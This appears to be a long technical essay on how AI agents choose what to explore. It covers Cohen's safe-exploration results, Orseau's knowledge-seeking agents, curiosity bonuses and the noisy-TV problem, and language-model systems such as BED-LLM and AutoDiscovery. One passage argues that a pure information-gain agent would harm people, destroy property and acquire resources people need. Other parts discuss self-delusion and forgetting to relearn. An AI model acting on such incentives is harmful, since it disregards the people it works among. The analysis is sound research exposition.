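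The first step in the argument is that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose the computer has heated a sealed vial four times, with poor results, and will never do it again. A program could describe a world that matches everything the computer has seen so far, but in which a fifth heating would bring the maximum reward forever. In that world, the computer would fall short of the best policy for the rest of its life without ever seeing any sign of it. The guarantee covers every computable environment, including this one, so the computer has to heat a vial a fifth time. The same reasoning applies to a sixth heating, and to any other finite series of actions that the computer keeps having opportunities to take.

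This step relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent is not already on course to receive near-maximal rewards forever. If it were, it would have nothing to gain from a fifth heating.

If some series of actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Because the attempts never end, its chance of surviving them all is zero. The agent can avoid this only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent with ordinary powers in the real world would usually be able to destroy itself. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which the opportunities may continue but don't keep arising regularly.

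The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it could come long after the machine has gone out of use. The conclusion also depends on how strong a guarantee the designer wants. A designer willing to rule out worlds in which a fifth heating brings endless reward would not have to accept it. But then the agent might miss a real opportunity of that kind, as the agent with two buttons did. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable.

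So refusing to experiment was a failure in the agent with the dogmatic prior, but it may be good sense in an agent that works with explosives. Both agents believe that heating would be disastrous. Testing that belief by heating something would mean taking the risk, so they need evidence from another source.

### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose getting that evidence from a mentor, such as a person who knows the work. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward most of the time. It may let the mentor choose the next action when it expects to learn enough from watching. The researchers prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

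They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, traps and dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

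The test favoured Mentee because its mentor knew where every trap was, whereas no chemist knows every hazard in a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may still be safe to follow without recognising danger. Some harmful series of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, but might not notice the danger if a machine proposed them. This is a reason to let the mentor choose actions instead of only vetoing them.

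Mentee's guarantee doesn't rule out its choosing a fatal action because its world model wrongly predicts that the action will be profitable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with a pessimistic agent. The agent gathers its world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a chosen level. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those models.

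Suppose the computer has three models with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under these models, heating is worth 1, 0.9 and 0 respectively, and cooling is worth 0.5 under all three. An ordinary agent would heat, since heating averages 0.87. A pessimistic agent with the level set at 0.8 considers only the first two models and also heats. With the level at 0.95, it must include the third model, which makes the worst case for heating 0, so it cools.

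This agent also consults a mentor, more often when the mentor might earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case. The mentor provides evidence that an agent with a dogmatic prior never gets. If the chemist heats a vial and no disaster follows, the third model loses its support, and the computer can start heating vials itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designers like, never cause an event that has not happened before. Such an event happens only if the agent's mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to describe the event, but it must belong to a class they considered when choosing the agent's models. The agent also does at least as well as its mentor in the long run. Like AIXI, it is an idealisation that no computer could run in full.

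Both agents rely on the mentor for deliberate exploration, so they may never discover a valuable reaction that no chemist would think of trying. Cohen and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee than matching a mentor, without leading the agent to destruction, but in 2020 they knew of none for general environments.

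## Agents whose only goal is to learn

Mentee and the pessimistic agent learn about their environment to collect more reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes a knowledge-seeking agent whose only goal is to explore its whole environment as well as it can. Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because it needs a teacher to define its rewards, which the knowledge-seeking agent does not.

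The agent uses the same weighted mixture of hypotheses and planning method as AIXI, and differs only in its utility function. Orseau's first versions of this function worked properly only in a deterministic world.

### Preferring improbable observations

The 2011 agents favour observations they considered unlikely. Let ξ(*e*) be the probability that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gave to an observation *e* before it arrived. One version gets a utility of −ξ(*e*), and the other gets −log ξ(*e*). Using logarithms to base 2, if the laboratory computer gave a blue vial a probability of 1/8, seeing one has a utility of −0.125 in the first version and 3 in the second. A result with a probability of 1/2 has lower utilities, −0.5 and 1.

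Aslanides and colleagues call these the Square and Shannon agents, after the formulas for their average utility. The Square agent's average utility is minus the sum of the squared probabilities in its forecast. The Shannon agent's is the entropy of its forecast, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty.

Seeking out unlikely results makes sense if each hypothesis predicts exactly one result. Suppose the vial contains one of eight equally likely compounds, and a reagent turns each of them a different colour. Each colour has a probability of 1/8, and seeing it rules out the other seven compounds. The probability of a result is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict it, so a less likely result rules out a larger share of the probability.

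When events are random, an outcome can be unpredictable without teaching the agent anything useful. Someone who knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, but learns nothing about the coin by tossing it again. Leike explains that this randomness distracts the agent from working out which environment it is in.

### Measuring the change in beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, based utility on information gain instead. In the form that Aslanides and colleagues use, this is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards:

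$$\text{IG}(e)=\text{Ent}(w)-\text{Ent}(w\mid e),\qquad \text{Ent}(w)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu$$

Here *ν* is a hypothesis and *w* is its weight. Eight equally likely compounds have an entropy of 3 bits. If the reagent identifies the compound, the entropy falls to 0, so the gain is 3 bits.

To choose an experiment, the agent needs the average gain over all the results it might see. Writing out both entropies gives

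$$\sum_e \xi(e)\,\text{IG}(e)=-\sum_\nu w_\nu\log_2 w_\nu+\sum_e\sum_\nu \xi(e)\,w_{\nu\mid e}\log_2 w_{\nu\mid e}$$

By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a hypothesis is its old weight times *ν*(*e*)/ξ(*e*), where *ν*(*e*) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the result. Substituting this turns the last term into

$$\sum_e\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)\left[\log_2 w_\nu+\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}\right]$$

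The probabilities that each hypothesis gives to the possible results add up to 1. The part containing log *w* therefore adds up to the sum of *w* log *w*, which cancels the first term in the previous equation. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{IG}]=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one forecast departs from another and is 0 when they are the same. The expected gain is the average divergence of each hypothesis's forecast from the mixture's, weighted by the agent's belief in each hypothesis before the experiment. Aslanides and colleagues print the formula with the weights after the observation, but the derivation requires the weights from before it. The agent therefore values an experiment to the extent that its hypotheses disagree about the result.

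Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give heating a 0.8 and a 0.2 probability of producing crystals. Their mixture gives a probability of 0.5, and each hypothesis has a divergence of 0.28 bits from the mixture, so the expected information gain from heating is 0.28 bits. If both hypotheses gave crystals a probability of 0.5, the result would be harder to predict under either hypothesis, but the expected information gain would be 0.

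The expected gain is never negative, although a single result can leave the agent less certain. If it was 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and a surprising result brings it down to 50%, the entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The agent still runs such experiments because, on average, the other possible results make up for the loss.

### A test and a box of random strings

Suppose the laboratory computer can either apply the reagent to the vial or press a button on a device that prints 10 random binary digits. The computer knows the device is random, so every hypothesis about the vial gives each of the 1,024 possible strings the same probability.

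| Utility function | Average utility of the reagent test | Average utility of the device | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ξ (2011) | −0.125 | −0.001 | Device |
| −log ξ (2011) | 3 | 10 | Device |
| Information gain (2013) | 3 | 0 | Test |

Both 2011 agents would keep pressing the button forever and never identify the compound, because another string always scores higher than the test. The 2013 agent runs the test and then stops valuing it too, because a repeat would provide no information.

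The 2013 agent may still try the device if it doesn't already know that the device is random. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to the device being random and 0.5 to it printing one fixed string forever, with every string equally likely. Its uncertainty about the device is 6 bits. The first printed string removes 5 of them, which is more than the test would, so the agent presses the button first. Pressing again would remove only about 1 more bit, so the agent runs the test next and then returns to the device. If the second string differs from the first, the agent knows the device is random and stops pressing the button.

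### What the theorems establish

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises a proof by Orseau and his colleagues that, in every computable environment without chance, the value of either kind of agent's behaviour approaches that of the best possible policy with probability 1. "Value" here means the entropy or information the agent can still expect to collect, not reward. Orseau's original proof also restricts how far ahead the agent plans.

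Orseau and colleagues proved that, in environments that involve chance, the information-gain agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. The result holds for any countable set of hypotheses that includes the true environment, such as the set of all computable environments if the true one is computable. AIXI has such a guarantee only for the actions it takes.

The computer with the dogmatic prior never tried heating because it was 10/11 sure that heating would end all reward. If heating one vial would show whether this is true, a knowledge-seeking agent with the same beliefs would expect to gain about 0.44 bits from doing so. Cooling can't provide this information, so the knowledge-seeking agent eventually heats a vial. The threatened loss of reward doesn't deter it, because reward isn't part of its goal.

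Orseau and colleagues also report that a knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent that wanted to predict every possible future might jump into a trap where all its observations were the same, because it could predict them perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent gives such a trap no value because it would have nothing left to learn there.

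This protects the agent best when it is sure that something is a trap. Suppose the computer assigns a probability of 0.9 that heating a certain vial will permanently blind its camera. It could learn 5 bits from other experiments in the laboratory, and it expects to learn 0.47 bits from finding out what heating the vial does. In total, it expects 0.47 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.97 bits if it heats the vial first, and 5.47 bits if it runs the other experiments first. So it saves the dangerous experiment for last, but still runs it, because it expects to gain another 0.47 bits.

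Programs that stop producing observations cause another complication, because they make AIXI's forecast probabilities add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two hypotheses and two actions. The first action produces a 0 under one hypothesis and a 1 under the other, each with a probability of only 0.1, and otherwise produces nothing. The second action produces a 0 with a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, and otherwise produces nothing. An entropy-seeking agent scores the first action at 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second, which can't distinguish the hypotheses. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects the scores to 1 bit for the first action and 0 for the second.

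None of these agents could run exactly as defined. Leike and Hutter prove that a program could approach a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking policy by repeatedly revising its answer, but nobody could tell from watching it when the answer was good enough to use.

### Three agents in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of the agents in 2017, in a maze of 10 × 10 tiles. An agent could move in four directions or stand still, and could sense only which neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 on 75% of steps. The penalty was 1 for walking and 10 for bumping into a wall. The knowledge-seeking agents treated these rewards only as more observations.

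The researchers averaged 50 runs for each type of agent. The agents estimated the value of each action by simulating 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those six steps account for only about 6% of the discounted total, so the results describe agents that look much less far ahead than the ideal ones.

In one version, the agent knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed there, because the irregular rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict. A 75% chance of reward gives the Shannon agent 0.81 bits on every step, forever. With no information left to gain, the information-gain agent wandered at random, so it covered slightly more of the maze.

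In the other version, the agent was uncertain about every tile separately, including where the walls were. All three agents explored more, and the information-gain agent explored considerably more. In a run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it had found the dispenser by step 36 and was still ignoring it at step 172. By step 440 it had explored more than 90% of the maze and was revisiting tiles, because each visit made it slightly more certain whether that tile ever gave a reward.

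*AIXIjs*, the thesis behind these experiments, tested the effect of noise more directly by adding a tile that produced random observations. As the formulas predict, the Square and Shannon agents got stuck on the noise and didn't explore, while the information-gain agent explored normally.

More surprisingly, *AIXIjs* reports that when the layout was known, the Square and Shannon agents collected clearly more reward on average than the agent trying to maximise it, so judging the agents' goals by their reward would have given the wrong answer. The two agents stayed beside the dispenser because its irregular rewards attracted them, but Aslanides had no good explanation for why the reward maximiser did worse.

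The experiments were small, and in the first version the designers gave the agent a list of hypotheses that included the true one. The experiments show that the information-gain agent can tell noise from information it can learn when its hypotheses describe both correctly, but they don't test an agent that has no correct hypothesis about how its world works.

### Whether an agent can fake knowledge

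Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can easily fake rewards by manipulating its environment, but it can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in the environment. He wasn't certain, but he thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

The formula for expected gain supports him in the case he describes. If the computer composes an image of crystals and feeds it to its own camera, every hypothesis gives that image a probability of 1, so all the divergences are 0 and the expected gain is 0. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box depends on the same point.

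The claim doesn't hold for the 2011 agents, though. Orseau conceded that they might watch television static forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. An agent with a random-number generator could give itself this false knowledge without limit.

Even for the 2013 agent, the claim depends on which hypotheses the designer includes. The computer ignored the string-printing device because its hypotheses treated the strings as random. Suppose the designer replaces these with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, one for each possible next string. The device hasn't changed, but pressing the button now removes 10 bits of uncertainty, so the computer prefers it to the 3-bit test. By the computer's own standard this is not a mistake, although a chemist would consider the true fact it learns worthless.

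The agent's choice of experiments also depends on its starting weights. If the computer is almost certain which compound it has, it expects to learn little from a test that would teach another agent a lot. Orseau's agent needs no teacher to reward it, but someone still decides in advance what counts as knowledge. A designer who wanted the agent to learn chemistry rather than count scratches on the bench would have to build that preference into the hypotheses or their weights.

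Memory is another weak point, because a computer that lost its record of a vial could learn the same fact twice. If the agent measures its gain by entropy and counts the loss when it forgets, relearning only cancels the loss. If it doesn't count the loss, it can gain utility endlessly by forgetting and relearning. The standard theory rules this out by assuming the agent's history is always intact. Orseau and Ring have studied environments that can read and rewrite an agent's memory, and Orseau told Muehlhauser that such changes would generally be hard for an agent to detect.

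### Exploring as the whole task

Orseau also claims that the conflict between exploring and exploiting disappears. A knowledge-seeking agent gives up nothing by exploring, because exploring is its goal. It learns about its environment even from a disappointing experiment, by finding out which experiments are uninformative.

An agent whose only goal is to learn still has to choose between small gains in information now and larger ones later. Suppose scanning vials yields 1 bit per step, while setting up a spectrometer yields nothing for three steps and then 6 bits on the fourth. Over four steps, the spectrometer yields 6 bits and scanning yields 4. But an agent that looks only three steps ahead will scan vials, and if it makes the same comparison each time, it will never use the spectrometer while there are vials left to scan.

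The agent's interest in learning also comes from its utility function, the only part that distinguishes it from a reward maximiser. The agent is therefore not evidence that a machine can choose experiments without preferring some outcomes to others.

An agent that values only information gain gives no weight to pain, cost or ownership. If heating a chemist's last vial of a rare compound would yield 1 bit of information and storing it would yield none, the agent heats it. If the agent could learn more by exposing a person to the fumes than by sampling the air, exposing the person has the higher utility. The agent can also learn more if it runs for longer and has more cameras, so it has a reason to acquire electricity and equipment that people need.

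The agent has reason to protect things only as sources of information. It will scan a vial before burning it if burning would destroy evidence the scan could collect, and it has reason to preserve people as long as it expects to learn from them. It loses that reason once it can predict what a person will do, or can learn more from an experiment that harms them.

### Bursts of exploration

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds a knowledge-seeking component to an agent that maximises reward. The agent calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon, the number of steps that account for nearly all of its discounted reward. If that gain exceeds a threshold ε, it follows the most informative plan for that whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step of its best reward-seeking plan. In either case, it then recalculates.

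The threshold ε shrinks as the agent ages, and it also sets the length of each burst of exploration. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a burst lasts 230 steps when ε is 0.1, enough to cover all but 10% of the agent's discounted reward, and 459 steps when ε is 0.01, enough to cover all but 1%. As ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the agent starts exploring for smaller gains but explores for about twice as long each time. One reason to commit to a whole burst is that interrupting a long experiment halfway could waste it.

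Exploration becomes rarer because the agent runs out of things to learn. If its starting uncertainty (entropy) is 20 bits, it can't expect to gain more than 20 bits in its lifetime, so it can expect at most 200 bursts of exploration with an expected gain of 0.1 bits each. This argument requires finite starting uncertainty. Uncertainty over an infinite list of hypotheses can be infinite, so the designer has to choose starting weights that fall quickly enough along the list.

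Leike and Hutter explain that the method also needs an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. A fixed discount factor meets this condition. An agent whose horizon grew in proportion to its age might have to spend a fixed share of its life on each burst, and would then never settle into collecting reward.

During a burst, BayesExp ignores reward. If heating the last vial is the most informative plan, it heats the vial even when the chemist would have given it a reward of 100 for leaving the vial alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that BayesExp, among other agents, will end up destroyed or incapacitated in a sufficiently dangerous world, and their proof for BayesExp doesn't require the No Heaven Assumption. Their theorem is about agents that approach the best possible reward, so it doesn't directly cover a pure knowledge-seeking agent.

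### Adding knowledge to preference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, combines the two aims in every decision. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. In a common form, for a plan *π*, this is

$$G(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{Q(s\mid o,\pi)}{Q(s\mid \pi)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 P(o)\right]$$

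Here *o* is an observation and *s* is a hidden state of the world, such as which compound is in the vial. *Q* is the agent's forecast, and both averages are over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. The first average is the expected information gain about the hidden state. *P*(*o*) expresses preference as a probability, so it is high for observations the agent wants. The formula usually uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.

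Suppose the vial is equally likely to hold a compound that crystallises when heated or one that chars, and both stay liquid when cooled. The agent's preferences *P*(*o*) are 0.5 for crystals, 0.4 for liquid and 0.1 for ash. A plan's preference penalty is the average of −log *P*(*o*).

| Plan | Preference penalty | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.16 | 1 | 1.16 |
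| Cool | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |

The agent would cool the vial if it acted on preference alone, but it heats the vial because the one bit of information it expects to gain outweighs that preference. If the vial chars, the agent will cool the next one from the same batch, because heating it would reveal nothing new and certainly produce ash.

The first term closely resembles the utility of the 2013 agent. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes both in the same notation by treating each setting of the world model's parameters as a different possible environment. A knowledge-seeking agent then looks for observations that reveal the parameters. The paper points out that, because the exact calculation is not feasible, such an agent can also use the approximate methods used in active inference.

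Critics dispute where the information term comes from. Active inference starts from variational free energy, which an agent lowers by improving its explanation of the observations it already has. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that expected free energy is not the same quantity applied to the future, although supporters often present it that way. They derived what they considered the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations and found that minimising it discourages exploration. If they are right, curiosity doesn't follow from minimising free energy, and the information term needs its own justification. A designer could still include the term because it makes agents explore, which is Lattimore's reason for adding bursts to BayesExp.

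The formula also lets one bit of information offset a halving of *P*(*o*), whatever the information is about. If the hidden states include which of eight shelves the vial came from, reading the label adds 3 bits to the information term, even though the value of that information for deciding how to process the vial is 0. To make crystals matter more than shelf labels, the designer has to sharpen the preferences or leave the shelves out of the model.

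## How working systems choose what to explore or test

To calculate the expected information gain of a test exactly, an agent needs the probability of every possible result under every hypothesis. The agents in the 10 × 10 maze could come close because their designers gave them simple hypotheses about individual tiles. But if the laboratory computer's vial may contain any combination of 30 impurities, there are 2^30, or about a billion, hypotheses. Scoring a test with 10 possible results then takes about 10 billion probabilities, and scoring a plan of three such tests takes about a trillion. The computer would also have many plans to compare. If its world model is a neural network, every possible setting of the network's weights is a hypothesis, and no computer could go through them all.

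Working systems use substitutes that need less computation. Older systems reward an agent for events that tend to accompany learning, such as wrong predictions. Several newer systems sample a few hypotheses or answers from a language model and calculate with those, or prompt the model to pick the better of two ideas.

### Curiosity bonuses

In reinforcement learning, the usual substitute is a bonus added to the agent's reward at each step. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first version to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. If the laboratory computer predicts a blue vial and sees a red one, it gets a large bonus, because it has presumably found something it doesn't yet understand.

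According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), this bonus uses the error to estimate how useful an observation will be, which works if the error shrinks as the agent sees the same thing again. The error never shrinks on a screen of random images, so the agent collects the most reward by watching the screen forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The Square and Shannon agents got stuck on a noisy tile for much the same reason.

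*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze. Some of its agents predicted only the image features that their own actions could affect. Such agents should ignore a television they can't control, but one of their actions in this maze changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although agents that ran for long enough sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

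*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested an agent that seeks prediction errors on a 30 × 30 grid. In half of the grid, each cell had a learnable pattern of 200 pixels, while in the other half, every pixel was randomly on or off at each visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average error on the learnable cells was still 7.11. Guessing halfway between on and off for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about those cells.

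Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for learning progress, measured by how much its prediction error falls. On the same grid, this cut the error on the learnable cells to 2.94. The agent gets almost no reward for watching a random screen because its predictions never improve.

Another approach gives the agent a bonus of 1/√N for an observation it has seen N times. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that noise can also mislead an agent that uses this bonus. In its example, an agent can either inspect its environment to learn an unknown fact about it or keep a random display running. Suppose the display has shown four labels 25 times each. The next label gives a bonus of 1/√25 = 0.2, whereas a single label seen 100 times gives only 0.1. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore prefers the display, although it learns nothing about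 the world from it.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) has the agent predict the output of a neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains to reproduce the list, and the agent's bonus is the squared error, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations. The same image always produces the same list, so an agent watching a television that flips between a few images soon stops earning a bonus, but it may keep earning one if the images never repeat. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two further drawbacks: the method depends on a suitable starting network, and the bonus fades as the second network learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target numbers from a probability distribution.

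Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, rewards an agent for having control over what it observes. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry about its later observations. If the laboratory computer has four actions that lead to four distinct results, its empowerment is 2 bits. If it faces a screen that shows random images whatever it does, its empowerment is 0, so it gains no reward from watching the noisy television. But empowerment doesn't measure learning. A computer that already knows exactly what its four actions do still has 2 bits, and it is rewarded for keeping all four available.

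Some later methods stay closer to information gain. *Model-Based Active Exploration* trained several neural networks and sent its agent where their predictions disagreed. Once the networks have all learned that a screen is random, they agree about it, and the agent no longer earns a bonus for watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) went back to learning progress, citing evidence that people monitor their own progress as they explore. It still called reliable exploration around noise an open problem.

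An agent trained on one of these bonuses alone seeks novelty, learning or control for its own sake. When a designer adds the bonus to the reward for a task, exploration is meant to help the agent do the task, but the television in the maze still interfered.

### Asking the most informative question

Language models made it possible to get hypotheses in plain English. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses these models for Bayesian experimental design, a method of choosing each experiment by its expected information gain. Its experiments are questions, as in the game 20 Questions, where a player tries to identify what someone else has in mind.

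The simplest approach is to show the model the conversation so far and ask for the next question. But even GPT-4o regularly suggested answers that contradicted earlier replies, and it became too confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew. Exact Bayesian updating would avoid this but would mean running the model far too many times. BED-LLM takes a middle course:

1. The model suggests a varied batch of possible answers. It checks each one against the earlier replies, and the program discards those that conflict. The rest get equal probability.
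2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions. In 20 Questions, its prompt asks for questions that divide the possible answers roughly evenly.
3. For each question and each possible answer, the program reads off the model's probabilities for the reply and uses them to estimate the information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest estimate.
5. It adds the reply to the history and starts again.

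The estimate in the third step is

$$\text{EIG}(x)\approx\text{Ent}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n}p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{n}\text{Ent}\big(p(y\mid\theta_n,x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the reply, and each *θ* is one of the *N* possible answers that passed the check. The first term measures how uncertain the reply is now, and the second measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if the answer were known. The formula is a rearrangement of the knowledge-seeking agent's expected gain, computed over a small sample of hypotheses instead of all of them.

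Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the replies so far show that the target is a man born in the twentieth century.

| Question | Uncertainty of the reply | Uncertainty if the person were known | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
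| Was he born in the nineteenth century? | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

A program that used only the first column of numbers would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe. Hardly anyone knows which kind of metal Barack Obama prefers, so the answer would be unpredictable but would not help identify him.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with a second language model answering the questions. GPT-4o identified 45 of the animals when prompted directly and 93 with BED-LLM. The best earlier method, which chose the question that split the possible answers most evenly, got 83. The largest improvement was for Mistral Large on celebrities, from 19 to 91. The researchers report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting across all their tests.

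They also tested the method with parts removed. Without the check against earlier replies, GPT-4o's score on animals fell from 93 to 25. When GPT-4o picked the most informative of the same candidate questions by its own judgement, it scored 70, so doing the arithmetic explicitly helped substantially.

In a second test, the program asked simulated users five questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations got better ratings than those from direct prompting. A version that scored questions only by how uncertain the reply was did no better than direct prompting, probably because questions about taste often have unpredictable answers.

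A person decides what BED-LLM has to find out, so reading a shelf label scores nothing unless it bears on that target. The method looks only one question ahead, and it measures how much information an answer would provide, not how much that information would improve a decision.

### Rewarding useful searches

BED-LLM calculates information gain each time it asks a question. A developer could instead use information gain during training, so that a model learns which searches tend to help. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that look up documents before answering.

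The program samples 12 answers from the model without the documents and 12 with them. Another model groups answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The program adds up the probabilities in each group to estimate the probability the model assigns to each meaning. The information gain is how much the entropy of these probabilities falls when the model is given the documents.

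The gain can be negative. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a band having formed in Bolton and 0.2 to Leeds, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it then finds a misleading page about another band and moves to 0.5 each, its entropy rises to 1 bit, so the gain is −0.28 bits. A single result can also make the knowledge-seeking agent less certain, but its uncertainty doesn't increase on average. A language model has no such guarantee because it doesn't update its beliefs perfectly. Hu and colleagues regard the negative score as useful because it trains the model to avoid searches that confuse it.

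A page that misleads the model completely causes a worse problem. If the model starts at 0.5 each and ends up 95% sure of Leeds, its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, which counts as a gain of 0.71 bits for a mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore trained on a different quantity:

$$r=\log p(c^*\mid\text{documents})-\log p(c^*\mid\text{no documents})$$

Here *c*\* is the group of correct answers. In the example, the probability of Bolton falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the reward is about −3.3 bits.

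The full reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus a weight times the average of *r* over the model's searches. A small model answered 34.6% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks with a weight of 0.6, compared with 29.9% with a weight of 0. It scored 32.7% and 31.5% with the weights in between, and 30.4% and 32.0% with higher weights. Every positive weight tested did better than 0, but the scores vary so irregularly that part of the advantage of 0.6 may be luck.

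This training also serves someone else's goal, because the model learns to search for whatever helps answer the user's question. The training requires questions with known answers, so it cannot be used directly on unsolved research problems.

### Searching data for surprises

AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), chooses what to investigate in a dataset that a person gives it, without needing a question or an answer. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that propose an analysis, state a hypothesis about the result, write and run the code, and review the results.

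The program rewards hypotheses that change the model's mind. It asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the result of the analysis and then with it. If the model says yes *k*₁ times out of *n* before and *k*₂ times out of *n* after, the program estimates its average belief as

$$\text{before}=\frac{1+k_1}{2+n},\qquad\text{after}=\frac{1+k_1+k_2}{2+2n}$$

Suppose the dataset is the laboratory's log and the hypothesis is that older batches char more often. If 8 of the model's 10 replies are yes before it is given the analysis and 1 of 10 is yes afterwards, its estimated belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45. This crosses 0.5, so the program records a surprise. If the yes replies drop from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10, the estimate falls only from 0.92 to 0.59, because the formula pools the old replies with the new. The estimate stays above 0.5, so the program records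 no surprise, even though most of the replies changed from yes to no.

Agarwal and colleagues measure how much a result changes beliefs by Bayesian surprise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the beliefs after a result from those before it. Its average over an experiment's possible results equals the expected information gain. AutoDiscovery runs the analysis, checks whether the result was surprising, and uses this to choose where to look next, rather than calculating the average in advance. This approach is practical when an experiment is a few lines of code, but it would be expensive with real vials.

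The program arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on those above it. It chooses a branch by adding two terms:

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{\text{visits to the branch}}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\text{visits to its parent})}{\text{visits to the branch}}}$$

The first term is larger for branches that have produced surprises, and the second is larger for branches with few visits. Suppose *C* is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with 5 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27. A branch with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the program tries the second branch next.

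Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, allowing 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than the other search methods, one of which always expanded the best branch, and it ranked first on 17 datasets. Faulty code could also produce surprising results, so two annotators checked 175 experiments from one dataset. They judged about 98% of the implementations valid.

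Of these language-model systems, AutoDiscovery comes closest to seeking information for its own sake, but people still choose the data and decide what counts as a surprise. The score also depends on GPT-4o's beliefs, so a fact that every specialist knows can count as a discovery.

### A tournament of hypotheses

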